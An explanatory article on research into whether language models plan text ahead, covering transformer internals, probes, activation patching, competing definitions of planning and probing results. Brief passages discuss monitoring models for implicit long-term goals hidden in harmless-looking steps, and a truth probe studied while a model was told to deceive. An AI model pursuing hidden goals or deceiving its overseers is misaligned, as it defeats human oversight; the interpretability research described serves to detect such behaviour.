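# Ideation and trajectory modelling: studying how language models plan the text they write

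## How a language model writes, and the proposal to model its course

Ideation and trajectory modelling is a line of research into how far ahead a large language model plans what it will write. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each step produces only that token, with no outline of the rest. Yet the text often seems to follow a plan. A recipe moves from its ingredients to its instructions, and a couplet ends with a rhyme. Researchers study the numbers a model computes while it writes, and try to predict the later text from them or change it by altering them.

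The name comes from Nicky Pochinkov's 2023 post "Ideation and Trajectory Modelling in Language Models", where he set out the idea. His proposal depends on what happens inside a model between one token and the next.

### From one token to the next

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, divide a transformer into three parts. An input encoding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of blocks, also called layers, transforms these vectors; a model may have 12 layers, or 96, or more. At the top, a language modelling head converts a vector into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary.

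The textbook uses the example "So long and thanks for". The model turns the five tokens into five vectors and passes them up through the layers. The head uses the top vector at the last position, above "for", to compute a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The program picks a token, perhaps "all", adds it to the end of the text and repeats the procedure with six tokens.

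One way to pick the next token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture describes this as a local maximum, because the best token now may lead to a less probable sentence than the runner-up would have. The usual alternative is sampling. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and the program then draws a token at random in proportion to them. At temperature zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, so a prompt has, in principle, one continuation. Above zero, it has many, some far more likely than others.

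Neither method takes tokens after the next one into account. So if a word fits well with another word that comes ten tokens later, there are two possible explanations. The model may have chosen the later word to suit the text before it, or something about the later word may have influenced the probabilities the model computed for the earlier one. Both would produce the same text, so researchers look at the computation to tell them apart.

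The vector that a model holds at one position after one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of these vectors that has since become standard. Each position has a residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output and from which later layers read. Each layer has two components, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal computations of models, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

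$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the hidden states after that layer. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Unrolled, it makes every hidden state the sum of the original token vector and everything that the layers have added so far.

The stream has hundreds of numbers per position in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of it. Different layers can therefore keep different information in different parts of the same vector. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues also believe that part of the stream at a position often stores information about other tokens. If so, nothing in the architecture rules out storing information about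 tokens the model has not written yet.

Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. At each position $i$ an attention head computes a query vector $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from the hidden state there. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at position $i$ and at all positions before it, and uses the results as weights in a sum of the values:

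$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. A final matrix converts $a_i$ back to the width of the stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at position $i$. In effect, the head copies information from earlier positions to the current one, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ determine how much it copies from each.

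Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The pronoun refers to the chicken if the sentence continues "was too tired", and to the road if it continues "was too wide". A left-to-right model processes "it" before either ending exists, and they suggest that its hidden state at that point might carry something of both nouns. The model would be looking only a few words ahead, without settling on an ending, but the example shows how a hidden state can relate to text that is still undecided.

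The condition $j \le i$ in the sum prevents any position from drawing on a later one, so adding a token to the end of a text leaves all the earlier hidden states unchanged. Software for running language models therefore stores the keys and values of past positions in a KV cache and computes only the new position at each step. A state that the model computed while reading the prompt remains available to attention throughout the response. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) relies on this kind of retrieval, in which attention heads in much later layers recover what an earlier layer wrote at another token's position.

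Two limits follow from the same formulas. First, the text so far determines everything in the cache, so if the program deleted the cache, the model would recompute the same numbers from the tokens. Second, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. An attention head in layer 20 reads what layer 19 left at earlier positions, so a result that first appears in layer 19 can reach layer 5 at a later position only through the token the model writes. The state after the last layer affects only the choice of the next token, so a model that keeps information for use later in the text has to keep it below that point.

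### Two directions for following a hidden state

The hidden states of one run form a grid, with a column for every token position and a row for every layer. Researchers call a path through this grid a trajectory, and it can run across token positions, across layers, or both.

Going up a column shows how the prediction of a single token takes shape. *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (Sarfati, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats each layer as a step that moves the vector for a prompt to a new place, and studies the statistics of many such paths. Going along a row shows how the states change as a text proceeds. This practice is older. Barez and colleagues recount that Jeffrey Elman used it in 1991, when he plotted the hidden states of a small recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model, as it processed a sentence word by word. More recently, *Meandering on Manifolds*, from the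 interpretability company Goodfire, tracked how language models represent human emotions from one sentence of a short story to the next.

The row matters more for the question of where a text is heading, and it has been explored less. Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods for tracing a model's internal computation explain how it produced one specific token. Behaviour that unfolds over many generated tokens remains hard to trace.

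Three tools recur throughout this research. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property, such as the topic of the text, from a hidden state. A successful probe shows that the state contains the information, but not that the language model uses it. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it. The experimenter replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another run and checks whether the output changes. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), for instance, uses texts that differ only minimally between the two runs, so any change in the output has few possible causes. A steering vector is a direction that the experimenter adds to a hidden state to push the output towards a chosen property. Barez and colleagues cite a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests, and warn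 that finding it does not show that this is the only way the model represents refusal.

### The proposal

Pochinkov, who was then doing alignment research mostly on his own, labelled his post "Exploratory, and I may have confusions". The post collects questions and ideas for experiments and reports no results. He took the word "ideation" from psychology, where it means the forming of ideas, and said it might not be quite the right word. He used it to mean the propensity of a person or a model, in a given context, to favour some courses over others before producing anything. An observer who understood this propensity could anticipate the general direction of the output, and perhaps some of its details. For language models, he also called this "implicit trajectory planning".

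He compared a language model to a person facing a new but feasible task. The person thinks of several approaches, all from a rather narrow pool of ideas that seem relevant, then starts on one and switches if another begins to look better. He did not think that a model changes tactics consciously, but he wondered whether its text contains similar changes of course, and whether one could tell from the model's internals that a change or a dead end was coming.

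Prompts differ a good deal in how much they determine the text that follows. After "Sponge Cake Ingredients: 2 cups of self-rising flour", almost any model will write a recipe. After "Introduction" or "How do I", the possibilities are much wider, though the model will still lean towards certain subjects. He explained that the model's uncertainty about its next token fails as a measure of this openness, because the next token may be a near-certain line break while everything after it is open, or the exact next word may be in doubt while the general direction of the text is clear.

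His main example was the prompt "Explain what PDFs are". The abbreviation can mean a file format or, in statistics, a probability density function, and the response will explain one or the other. He wanted a predictor that takes the hidden states the model has computed by the end of the prompt and returns a short list of likely courses with a probability for each. For a half-written cake recipe, the list would give "baking/instructions" a probability of about 99.9%. One can already get such a list by having the model answer many times, but this takes time and computing power, and somebody has to read the answers. He expected a language model much smaller than the original to be enough for the predictor, because a broad category contains much less information than the text itself.

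The predictor should give the smallest set of courses that still includes every plausible one, and it should work at least for text generated at temperature zero. It should also be better at predicting what the model would write than how the prompt's source document actually continues. This difference helps separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of texts in general. A predictor that did equally well on both might only have learnt how texts usually continue, such as what tends to follow a list of ingredients.

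He suggested a test for the same difference. Suppose someone fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) so that one time in ten it explains PDF as "Precise and Dynamic Footwork", an invented sporting term. General knowledge of English would not suggest this reading, so if the predictor adds "sport" to its list at about 10% without being retrained, it must be getting the information from the model's hidden states.

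He also hoped that the predictor could estimate when a text would leave its course, and that it would work at higher temperatures, on prompts unlike those in its training data, and perhaps even on another model trained on the same data. Above all, he hoped experimenters could use it to remove one candidate course and so make the others more likely, though he thought this might not work in practice. Later researchers tested ideas close to two of his side questions. He asked how well one can predict the token two, ten or a hundred places ahead, and whether one could alter the hidden states around position 100 so that the text stays much the same until position 300 and changes only there.

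Later in 2023 he turned the idea into a project for AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on safety research. He planned to have a model generate a number of texts for each prompt, have a language model summarise each text as a chain of themes, and train a predictor of these chains. For a recipe title with a few ingredients, his mock-up gave a 99% chance that the next theme would be more ingredients. For the theme after that, it gave 75% to instructions, 15% to prose or a story, and 8% to a rating or review. He wanted the first version to be as simple as possible, so it would use a linear regression, in effect a probe, to predict the likely themes from the last layer's state at the end of the prompt. He suspected that the last layer would hold enough information, but allowed that it might have lost too much. That doubt has some basis in the architecture, since the last layer's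 state is used only to choose the next token.

He acknowledged that the proposal could fail in four ways. The predictor might not generalise beyond its training data. Its list might be so long that it included continuations the model would almost never write, or so short that it missed likely ones. It might be impossible to summarise every kind of text as themes that are both brief and useful. Or the premise might be wrong, because at the end of a prompt the model often contains too little information to support any prediction. The first three are engineering problems, but the last is a claim about language models, and the experiments he and others went on to run bear directly on it.

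Pochinkov's motive was safety. He worried that AI systems could have long-term goals that are implicit in many short steps and not stored anywhere. He gave the example of a robot whose only rule is to walk a mile north every day, if possible. The robot will eventually reach the North Pole and stay there, and an onlooker might say that it "wants" to be at the pole. But anyone who searched the robot for its goals would find only the rule about walking a mile north each day.

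A model with openly bad short-term goals, such as one that gives malicious advice, troubled him less because its developers would probably notice and retrain it. If a model encodes a long-term goal explicitly, researchers can at least look for it. Both checks miss a model whose individual steps all look fine but add up to something nobody intended. A tool that forecasts the course of a model's output could give warning before the model had gone far in a bad direction, though he doubted that a first version would do much to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

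The robot example also shows a difficulty with the proposal. The robot's end point follows from its rule and the shape of the Earth, so if the robot has no internal representation of the pole, reading its internal states will not reveal one. A predictor could still get the end point right by learning from many examples where robots in such a state end up. Similarly, a predictor of text could make accurate forecasts by learning what tends to follow a given hidden state, even if the language model represented nothing beyond the next few words. This hardly matters for a warning system, as long as the forecasts are accurate, but it is a serious problem for anyone who treats accurate forecasts as evidence that the model plans. How serious depends on what they mean by planning.

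## What would count as planning

Some researchers say that a language model plans if its hidden states make its later text predictable. Others require the model to represent a particular later word, write that word because of the representation, and choose the words before it to fit it. A model can easily meet the looser standard and fail the stricter one, so researchers can agree about what happens inside a model and still disagree about whether it plans.

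### Definitions that need only a decoder

The loosest definition comes from a later paper by Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, *ParaScopes* (2025), which calls it the Planning Decodability Hypothesis. A model plans at a given scale, such as a paragraph or a whole document, if information about content at that scale can be decoded from its hidden states before it writes the content. Any decoding method counts if it reconstructs later content better than chance and better than baselines without access to the hidden states.

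Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, look for one property of the response at a time. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ the response that the model gives under greedy decoding, and $H^\ell_x$ the hidden states at layer $\ell$ once the model has read the prompt. An attribute rule $g$ turns the response into a number or a label, for example its length in tokens or the animal that appears in a story. The experimenter then trains a probe $h_\theta$ to make the prediction

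$$h_\theta(H^\ell_x) \to g(y)$$

before the model has written anything. If the probe does clearly better than guessing, Dong and colleagues conclude that the model exhibits "response planning".

They also require the attribute to be global, meaning that the first token of the response cannot settle it. Without this rule every language model would qualify, since the state at the end of a prompt always determines the probabilities for the next token. Four of their six attributes describe the response itself: its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, and the option the model picks after explaining its choice. The other two compare the response with the facts, such as whether the model's answer to a hard question is correct. These are weaker candidates for a plan because a probe might predict a wrong answer from the difficulty of the question, with no information about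 what the model is going to write.

Under both definitions, a lot depends on how powerful the decoder is. At temperature zero, the hidden states of a prompt together determine the entire response, because the model computes the response from them. A decoder as capable as the model could therefore recover the whole response, even from the token vectors that enter the first layer, before any planning can have happened. This is a reason to use weak decoders. Dong and colleagues train networks with one small hidden layer, and one of the two *ParaScopes* methods relies on a linear map. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that a complex enough probe may infer a plan that the model does not have, and that their own methods may fail to decode a plan that exists.

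A probe can predict later tokens even when the task requires no planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives two examples: a model that always outputs the same token, and a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Even a weak probe could probably predict many later tokens in both cases.

A good baseline rules out the model that repeats one token, because the baseline can guess that token every time without the hidden states, so the probe has no advantage. The model that counts by twos is harder to exclude. After "4", its hidden state presumably contains the number 4, and a probe can learn to add 20 to predict the tenth number after that. The probe will beat a baseline that uses neither the hidden states nor the text, because that baseline has no information about the current number. Only a baseline that uses the text so far can match the probe. Like Pochinkov's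 robot, the counting model follows a simple rule that determines where it will end up.

### Definitions that need an intervention

Showing that a change to a hidden state changes the later text does not, on its own, exclude the counting model either. Suppose an experimenter replaces the state above "4" with a state from above "10" in another run. The model now writes 12 instead of 6, then reads that 12 in its own text and continues with 14 and 16. The intervention changes even the tenth number the model writes after it, although the model never represented anything beyond the next number. A causal test of planning therefore also has to show that the altered state represented the later token.

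Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use separate terms for what a hidden state contains and what it does. They study rhyming couplets, in which the model has to end the second line on a rhyme for the first. A position and layer hold a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe can predict the rhyming word substantially better from there than from other positions. This is stricter than decodability, because a topic that is equally readable everywhere in the text would not qualify. The position and layer are a *causally active planning site* if, in addition, replacing the hidden state there with one from a run heading for a different rhyme makes the model switch substantially towards that rhyme. A patch that only damaged the model's ability to rhyme would not qualify, because the patch has to produce a particular rhyme.

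Ma and Rui's test covers the rhyming word but not the words before it. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) includes those words by dividing planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model forms representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a goal token, which it will write later. In backward planning, it uses these representations to generate the tokens in between. Planning succeeds when the representations causally affect the production of the goal token and when the tokens in between make the goal token more likely.

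To test the effect of the tokens in between, Maar and colleagues remove the last word from the second line of a couplet and have the model complete the line without seeing the first. For example, they cut "trick" from "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the model still produces a word with the intended rhyme more often than it does for lines from other couplets, the earlier words in the line made that rhyme more likely.

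Hanna and Ameisen set two similar conditions, both causal. For forward planning, a representation of a token or concept must cause the model to output it at least two tokens after the end of the input. For backward planning, the same representation must cause the model to write a context that "licenses" the token, meaning one in which the token fits. Maar and colleagues require only that a representation encodes something about the goal, and bring in causation when they define success, so the two papers use "forward planning" in different senses.

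Hanna and Ameisen explain the need for backward planning with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". After reading "Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would satisfy their condition for forward planning and more than satisfy decodability. But a model can write "is" without knowing the capital of Texas. Unless the early representation of Austin helps to produce "is", the model has recalled a fact early without adapting its text to it.

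Backward planning is also harder to demonstrate. An experimenter can easily show that an intervention changed the words before the goal, but it is much harder to show that the new words suit the new goal better than the old ones did. Hanna and Ameisen admit that it is difficult to measure whether a context permits one particular word or many words equally.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, avoid this difficulty with a definition that a partly automated procedure can check. They use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks hidden states down into a large number of features, of which only a few are active at a time. For a feature to count as planning, it has to meet two criteria:

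- *Future-token encoding.* The feature's direction, converted into scores for the vocabulary, ranks the later token among the top few.
- *Precursor influence.* The experimenter subtracts a multiple of that direction from the residual stream at an earlier position and lets the model write on. The next token has to change, at least one token between it and the later token has to change, and the later token has to disappear from the output.

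Nainani and colleagues contrast planning with improvisation. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a model could write most of the second line and choose a rhyme such as "rabbit" or "habit" only when it reaches the end. A feature for "rabbit" would then matter just before the model writes the word, and altering it earlier would make no difference. They also use a "can't say" category for cases where the later token already occurs in the prompt, so the model may simply be attending to it, and cases where the intervention reduces the output to nonsense.

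Nainani and colleagues' criteria rule out plans that leave the next token unchanged, but allow any change in the intermediate tokens, whether or not it helps set up the later token. They do not claim that the definition is complete. Two of their working assumptions are that a feature that promotes a token is related to that token, and that planning always affects the intermediate tokens.

### One sentence under each definition

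Hanna and Ameisen's main example is "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". In English, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, so a model that picks the right article by more than luck or habit must have some information about a word it has not yet written.

Under decodability, the model plans if a decoder can predict "accountant" from the state above "is". This is easy to satisfy, because the state probably contains information about financial records and the decoder can learn for itself that accountants handle those. Response planning has the same weakness when the attribute $g(y)$ is the profession named in the response. This attribute is admissible because "an" alone does not determine the profession.

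Applying Ma and Rui's terms to this sentence requires comparing "is" with the other positions and then patching it. The experimenter might replace the state above "is" with the one from a prompt that describes a therapist. If the model then writes "a bookkeeper", the patch has changed the article, but the model has still used "financial records" in the prompt to produce a profession that fits both. "Is" would be a causally active planning site only if the model tended to write "therapist" after the patch.

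Hanna and Ameisen require that a representation of "accountant" cause both "accountant" and the "an" before it. They report finding this in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, a model family from Alibaba. The example also meets Maar and colleagues' standard for the words in between, because "an" makes "accountant" more likely by ruling out "bookkeeper". A sceptic could say that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word and so isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also choose the right verb in "there is 1 dog left", where the number comes after the verb and "is 1" is much less plausible as a single word.

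Taken literally, Nainani and colleagues' definition excludes the example because it requires a change in some token between the next one and the later one, and no token comes between "an" and "accountant". They probably had longer gaps in mind, but the example shows that a model that meets a strict definition of planning does not necessarily meet all the looser ones.

A strict definition of planning may require little foresight. Looking one word past the next can be enough to meet it. Decoding the topic of the next paragraph from a model's internal state may not be, because that state may have no influence on the paragraph.

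### Why a readable state may have no effect

Decodability has the advantage of making planning testable without assuming a mechanism. It also applies to long stretches of text, for which nobody has a good causal test. Maar and colleagues chose rhymes and answers to questions because they could predict what kind of word would appear and where. A paragraph about Mayan architecture has no single goal word, and it is unclear what it would mean for the preceding text to license such a paragraph. Interventions can also miss a plan because, as Hanna and Ameisen point out, if several features contribute to a choice, an experimenter may have to alter all of them to see a strong effect.

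The case against decodability is that probes can recover information that a model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with small networks that turn sentences into vectors. They trained the networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense using the networks' sentence vectors, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses.

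Much of the information about tense came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the same type of network started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on ordinary data fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But the ready-made vectors don't explain everything. In a synthetic task, the networks encoded a property considerably above chance even though it was random noise with respect to the task. These networks are much simpler than current language models, but Ravichander and colleagues knew in advance that the property was useless for the task, so the result establishes that a network can encode information its task doesn't require.

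*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) summarises two checks that researchers use on probing results. The first, a control task, assigns random labels to words and trains the same kind of probe on them. If the probe does well on random labels, it can memorise words, so its success on real labels means less. The second, from Elazar and colleagues, removes the direction that the probe found from the hidden states and measures how much the model's performance drops. Only the second check gives evidence about what the model uses, because the control task tests the probe.

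A direction that matters to the model may still include features the model doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model answered "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. They listed the features that aligned most with the probe's direction and the features to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only about 12% of the features were on both lists. Removing these shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped about 6%, and removing the same number of random features flipped 1%. This was a small study of one probe and one-word answers, so the percentages may not hold for longer text.

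A failed probe does not show that a state is irrelevant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in models that count objects in images, probes could recover little about the count from some middle-layer states, although patching those states changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from the states at the objects' positions, but patching those states had no effect. Even when patching a state changes the answer, the state may carry either the answer itself or only an intermediate signal that later layers need.

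The problem of unused information particularly affects predictions about later text. A prompt about sponge cake leaves traces of cake in the hidden states, if only because they help predict the next word, and a probe can use them to predict the subject of the next paragraph. Controlled training can separate such "breadcrumbs" from "pre-caching", where a model computes something specifically for later use. Ma and Rui describe a similar possibility for couplets. If the model attends strongly from the line break to the rhyming word of the first line, the state at the line break will contain information about the rhyme even if no later computation uses it from there.

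Dong and colleagues write that whether the representations influence the response needs further investigation. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with animals in stories. When they replaced the states at the end of the prompt with those from another story, the animal seldom changed to the one from that story. A successful probe is a good reason to try an intervention, and it may be enough when the aim is only to forecast the text, but it is incomplete evidence that a model plans.

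### The dimensions of a plan

Plans also differ in ways unrelated to the strength of the evidence for them, and Pochinkov later distinguished seven of these. *Time horizon* is how far ahead the model represents its output, from the next phrase to the whole response. *Specificity* is how much detail the representation contains, such as a vague theme, an outline of sections or an exact word. The range of *options* is how many possible continuations the model represents at once; his original proposal was to list the likely ones. These vary independently. For example, a model can plan for a specific animal to appear much later in a story, or it can represent many continuations of "Introduction", all of them vague.

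*Dependency* between steps is how much one part of a plan constrains another. A model may need to decide whether a claim is true before it can argue for either of two conclusions, and each conclusion may need further steps in a fixed order. Rhymes and articles involve very little dependency. Maar and colleagues cite an argument by Kambhampati and others that a system which takes constant time per token cannot do principled reasoning on its own. Maar and colleagues reply that such a system could still do simpler, heuristic planning, and that shaping a line of verse does not require much planning. None of the definitions above requires a model to compare several sequences of steps and choose the best, which is what planning means in a game such as chess.

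Researchers use the words *implicit* and *explicit* for different things. For Maar and colleagues, planning is implicit when it stays in the hidden activations and explicit when the model writes it out. Pochinkov treats that as a separate dimension, *internal* or *written out*. He calls planning implicit when a model keeps or computes information because that kind of information often proves useful later, and explicit when the model represents a constraint on its future output and changes what it does now to meet it. He extends the robot example to illustrate the difference. Two robots each walk a mile north every day and leave identical tracks in the snow, but one does so because it wants to reach the North Pole, while the other has no interest in the pole.

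*Consistency*, the last of the seven, is about whether a model decides once or again at every token. The architecture allows a model to choose "rabbit" at the end of the first line and retrieve that choice through attention until it writes the word, or to work out the rhyme from "grab it" again at each word. Either process could produce the same couplet, and a probe might find "rabbit" throughout the second line in both cases. Pochinkov suspects that planning in the fullest sense means keeping to a course for a long time while remaining able to change it.

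## Probes that predict later words and features of the whole response

Probing takes little compute and can be used to look for information about any property of later text that a researcher can label. The researcher has the model respond to many prompts and stores the hidden states at a chosen position. This is often the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole prompt but has not started its response. The researcher then labels each response, for example with its length or the animal it mentions, trains the probe on some of the pairs of hidden state and label, and tests it on the rest.

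When the label is one of a fixed set, the simplest probe is linear:

$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, and the matrix $W$ has one row of weights for each label. A label's score is the dot product of its row with $h$, plus the matching entry of $b$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to give the correct labels as much probability as possible, while the language model stays fixed. To predict a number such as length, researchers drop the softmax and fit a single weighted sum, $w^\top h + b$. Some add a small hidden layer, which makes the probe an MLP and lets it combine the entries of $h$ nonlinearly.

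A model has dozens of layers, and if a researcher trains a probe on each one and reports the best test score, that score is partly due to chance. The usual remedy is to choose the layer using a validation set, separate from the training and test data. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene or abstain, chooses the layer using only the training data.

The simplest baseline for a probe always predicts the most common label. A tougher one is a classifier that uses the words of the prompt but no hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses both, and counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the better of the two. Its text classifier counts words and pairs of words in the question, gives less weight to those that occur in many questions (TF-IDF), and fits a logistic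 regression to the result. If this simple method predicts the label as well as the probe does, the probe may have picked up only the wording of the prompt.

### Single tokens a few places ahead

In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues tested whether one hidden state contains information about more than the next token. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model uses the hidden state at "in" to predict "New", and they tested whether that state also contains information about "York".

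The simplest of their four methods is the linear probe described above, which has a row of weights for each of the 50,400 tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary. A variant predicts the top-layer state at the later position and uses the model's own head to turn that state into a token. For the third method, they inserted the state at "in" into runs on a few fixed, unrelated prompts, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and checked whether the model then predicted "New York City". The fourth replaces the fixed prompts with a learned one, a set of ten vectors trained to bring out the later tokens.

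The learned prompt did best, predicting the token after next correctly about half the time at layer 14, its best layer, compared with about a quarter for the linear methods and a fifth for the fixed prompts. A bigram baseline, based on counts of neighbouring tokens in 900,000 documents, reached 20.1%. Accuracy fell slowly with distance. For multi-token names, the learned prompt scored 44%, 42% and 37% at two, three and four tokens ahead, and Pal and colleagues found that text in general was about as predictable or slightly more so. They did not test beyond four tokens. The next token was easiest to predict from the last layer and later tokens from the middle layers, as the architecture would suggest.

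These figures probably overstate how much information about later tokens the state contains. Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the document's next token correctly, so the text was easier than average. And when they tested whether the model could produce "York" from a moved state, they also gave it the token "New". A language model can easily predict "York" after "New", so some of the learned prompt's accuracy must come from the tokens in between. The linear methods receive only the state, and at layer 14 they beat the bigram baseline by about five percentage points. The learned prompt also did much better on predictable text, getting the token after next right 95% of the time when GPT-J was more than 90% confident and 26% of the time when its confidence was below 30%.

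Ma and Rui ran a similar test on newer models as a control for their work on rhyme. They had the models continue 1,200 sequences from The Pile, the text GPT-J was trained on, by greedy decoding. They then trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the token $k$ places ahead, using 1,000 sequences for training and 200 for validation. The baseline was a unigram model, which uses only the overall frequency of each token. The probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens it was no better than the baseline at any layer of the three models, even when Ma and Rui counted a prediction as correct if the token was among the probe's top five. Probes at the line break in couplets did far better, although the rhyming word also comes eight tokens later on average.

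The result rules out the strong general claim that hidden states routinely contain the exact words of the next sentence in a form that a linear probe can pick up. It is less informative about weaker kinds of foresight. For Qwen3-32B, a probe over the whole vocabulary has about 780 million weights but was trained on roughly 100,000 positions, so it had little chance to learn uncommon words. The target is also strict, because one extra adjective would shift every later word by one place even if the model were heading firmly towards a particular subject.

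### Attributes of the whole response

Dong and colleagues tested six attributes that don't depend on the exact position of any word, such as the length of a response or the animal in a story. They tested each attribute on two sets of prompts.

| Attribute | Sources of prompts | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | UltraChat, AlpacaEval | number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | GSM8K, MATH | number of steps in the solution to a maths problem |
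| Story character | TinyStories, ROCStories | which of four animals the next sentence introduces |
| Multiple-choice answer | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA | which of five options the model picks after explaining |
| Answer confidence | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge | whether the option it picks is correct |
| Factual consistency | CREAK, FEVER | whether its verdict on a statement matches the truth |

Dong and colleagues used four models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2), each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The probes were MLPs with one hidden layer of between 1 and 1,024 units. They split the data 60:20:20 into training, validation and test sets, searched over layers and probe sizes, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

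For length and number of reasoning steps, the probes' predictions clustered around the true values for the fine-tuned models and showed weaker but still positive correlations for the base models. On the other four attributes, the probes beat random guessing for both kinds of model, as measured by F1 score, which is close to accuracy here because the classes were balanced. Hanna and Ameisen later repeated the animal experiment and obtained F1 scores between 0.6 and 0.7 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they described as similar to the original findings. Guessing among four equally common animals would give about 0.25.

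To enlarge the dataset, Dong and colleagues used states from partway through responses as well as from the end of the prompt. They cut these responses off several tokens before the revealing point, such as the animal's name, and took the state at the cut. They put each cut response in the same split as its original, so the test set also contains both kinds of example. A story may already have given clues by the cut, which makes the scores harder to interpret as predictions made before the model writes anything. Hanna and Ameisen used only states from the end of the prompt, so the animal result at least does not depend on the cut responses.

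The probes also worked on prompts from a different source, though less accurately. For instance, a probe trained on GSM8K's grade-school problems gave predictions that correlated strongly with the number of steps on the MATH problems. Dong and colleagues conclude that the probes detect patterns tied to the task rather than to a particular dataset. But the probes could still be relying on clues in the wording, because some clues would carry over between datasets. For example, a longer word problem probably needs more steps in either dataset.

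Small probes were enough, with performance levelling off at around 8 hidden units for the two attributes that involve correctness, 16 for length and steps, and 32 for animals and multiple-choice answers. Length and steps were easiest to predict from the middle layers, and animals and answers from later ones. The correctness attributes could be predicted about equally well from any layer after the first few. Dong and colleagues argue that this gradual build-up points to learned computation "rather than simple statistical correlations". But a probe has to fail before the first attention step even if a single word elsewhere in the prompt is enough to predict the label. At that point, the state at the last position contains only the last token, which the prompt template makes the same for every prompt. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the scores were high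 at every layer but the first, as one would expect if attention had simply brought in words from the opening sentence of the story.

To study the effect of model size, Dong and colleagues tested probes for response length and the animal in a story on instruction-tuned models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within each of four model families, the probes predicted better on larger models, but a larger model from one family did not necessarily beat a smaller one from another. The researchers left out the correctness attributes because large models answered too many of the questions correctly to give balanced data. Hanna and Ameisen's F1 scores for the Qwen3 family did not rise steadily with size. They were near 0.6 for the 8B and 32B models and below 0.5 for the other sizes, including 14B. A larger model probably also represents the prompt in more detail, so better predictions need not mean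 more planning.

#### During the response

Dong and colleagues also applied their trained probes for story animals and answer confidence at evenly spaced points through each response. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as three phases: the model outlines the response, then attends to local wording, and finally has enough context for the outcome to be clear.

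The late rise can occur without a plan, because the text narrows the possibilities as it approaches the animal's name. The dip in the middle could come from the probes' training. The training examples came from the end of the prompt and from points shortly before the revealing word, so a probe may do worse in between, where it had few examples. Training a separate probe for each stretch of the response would show whether the information really fades.

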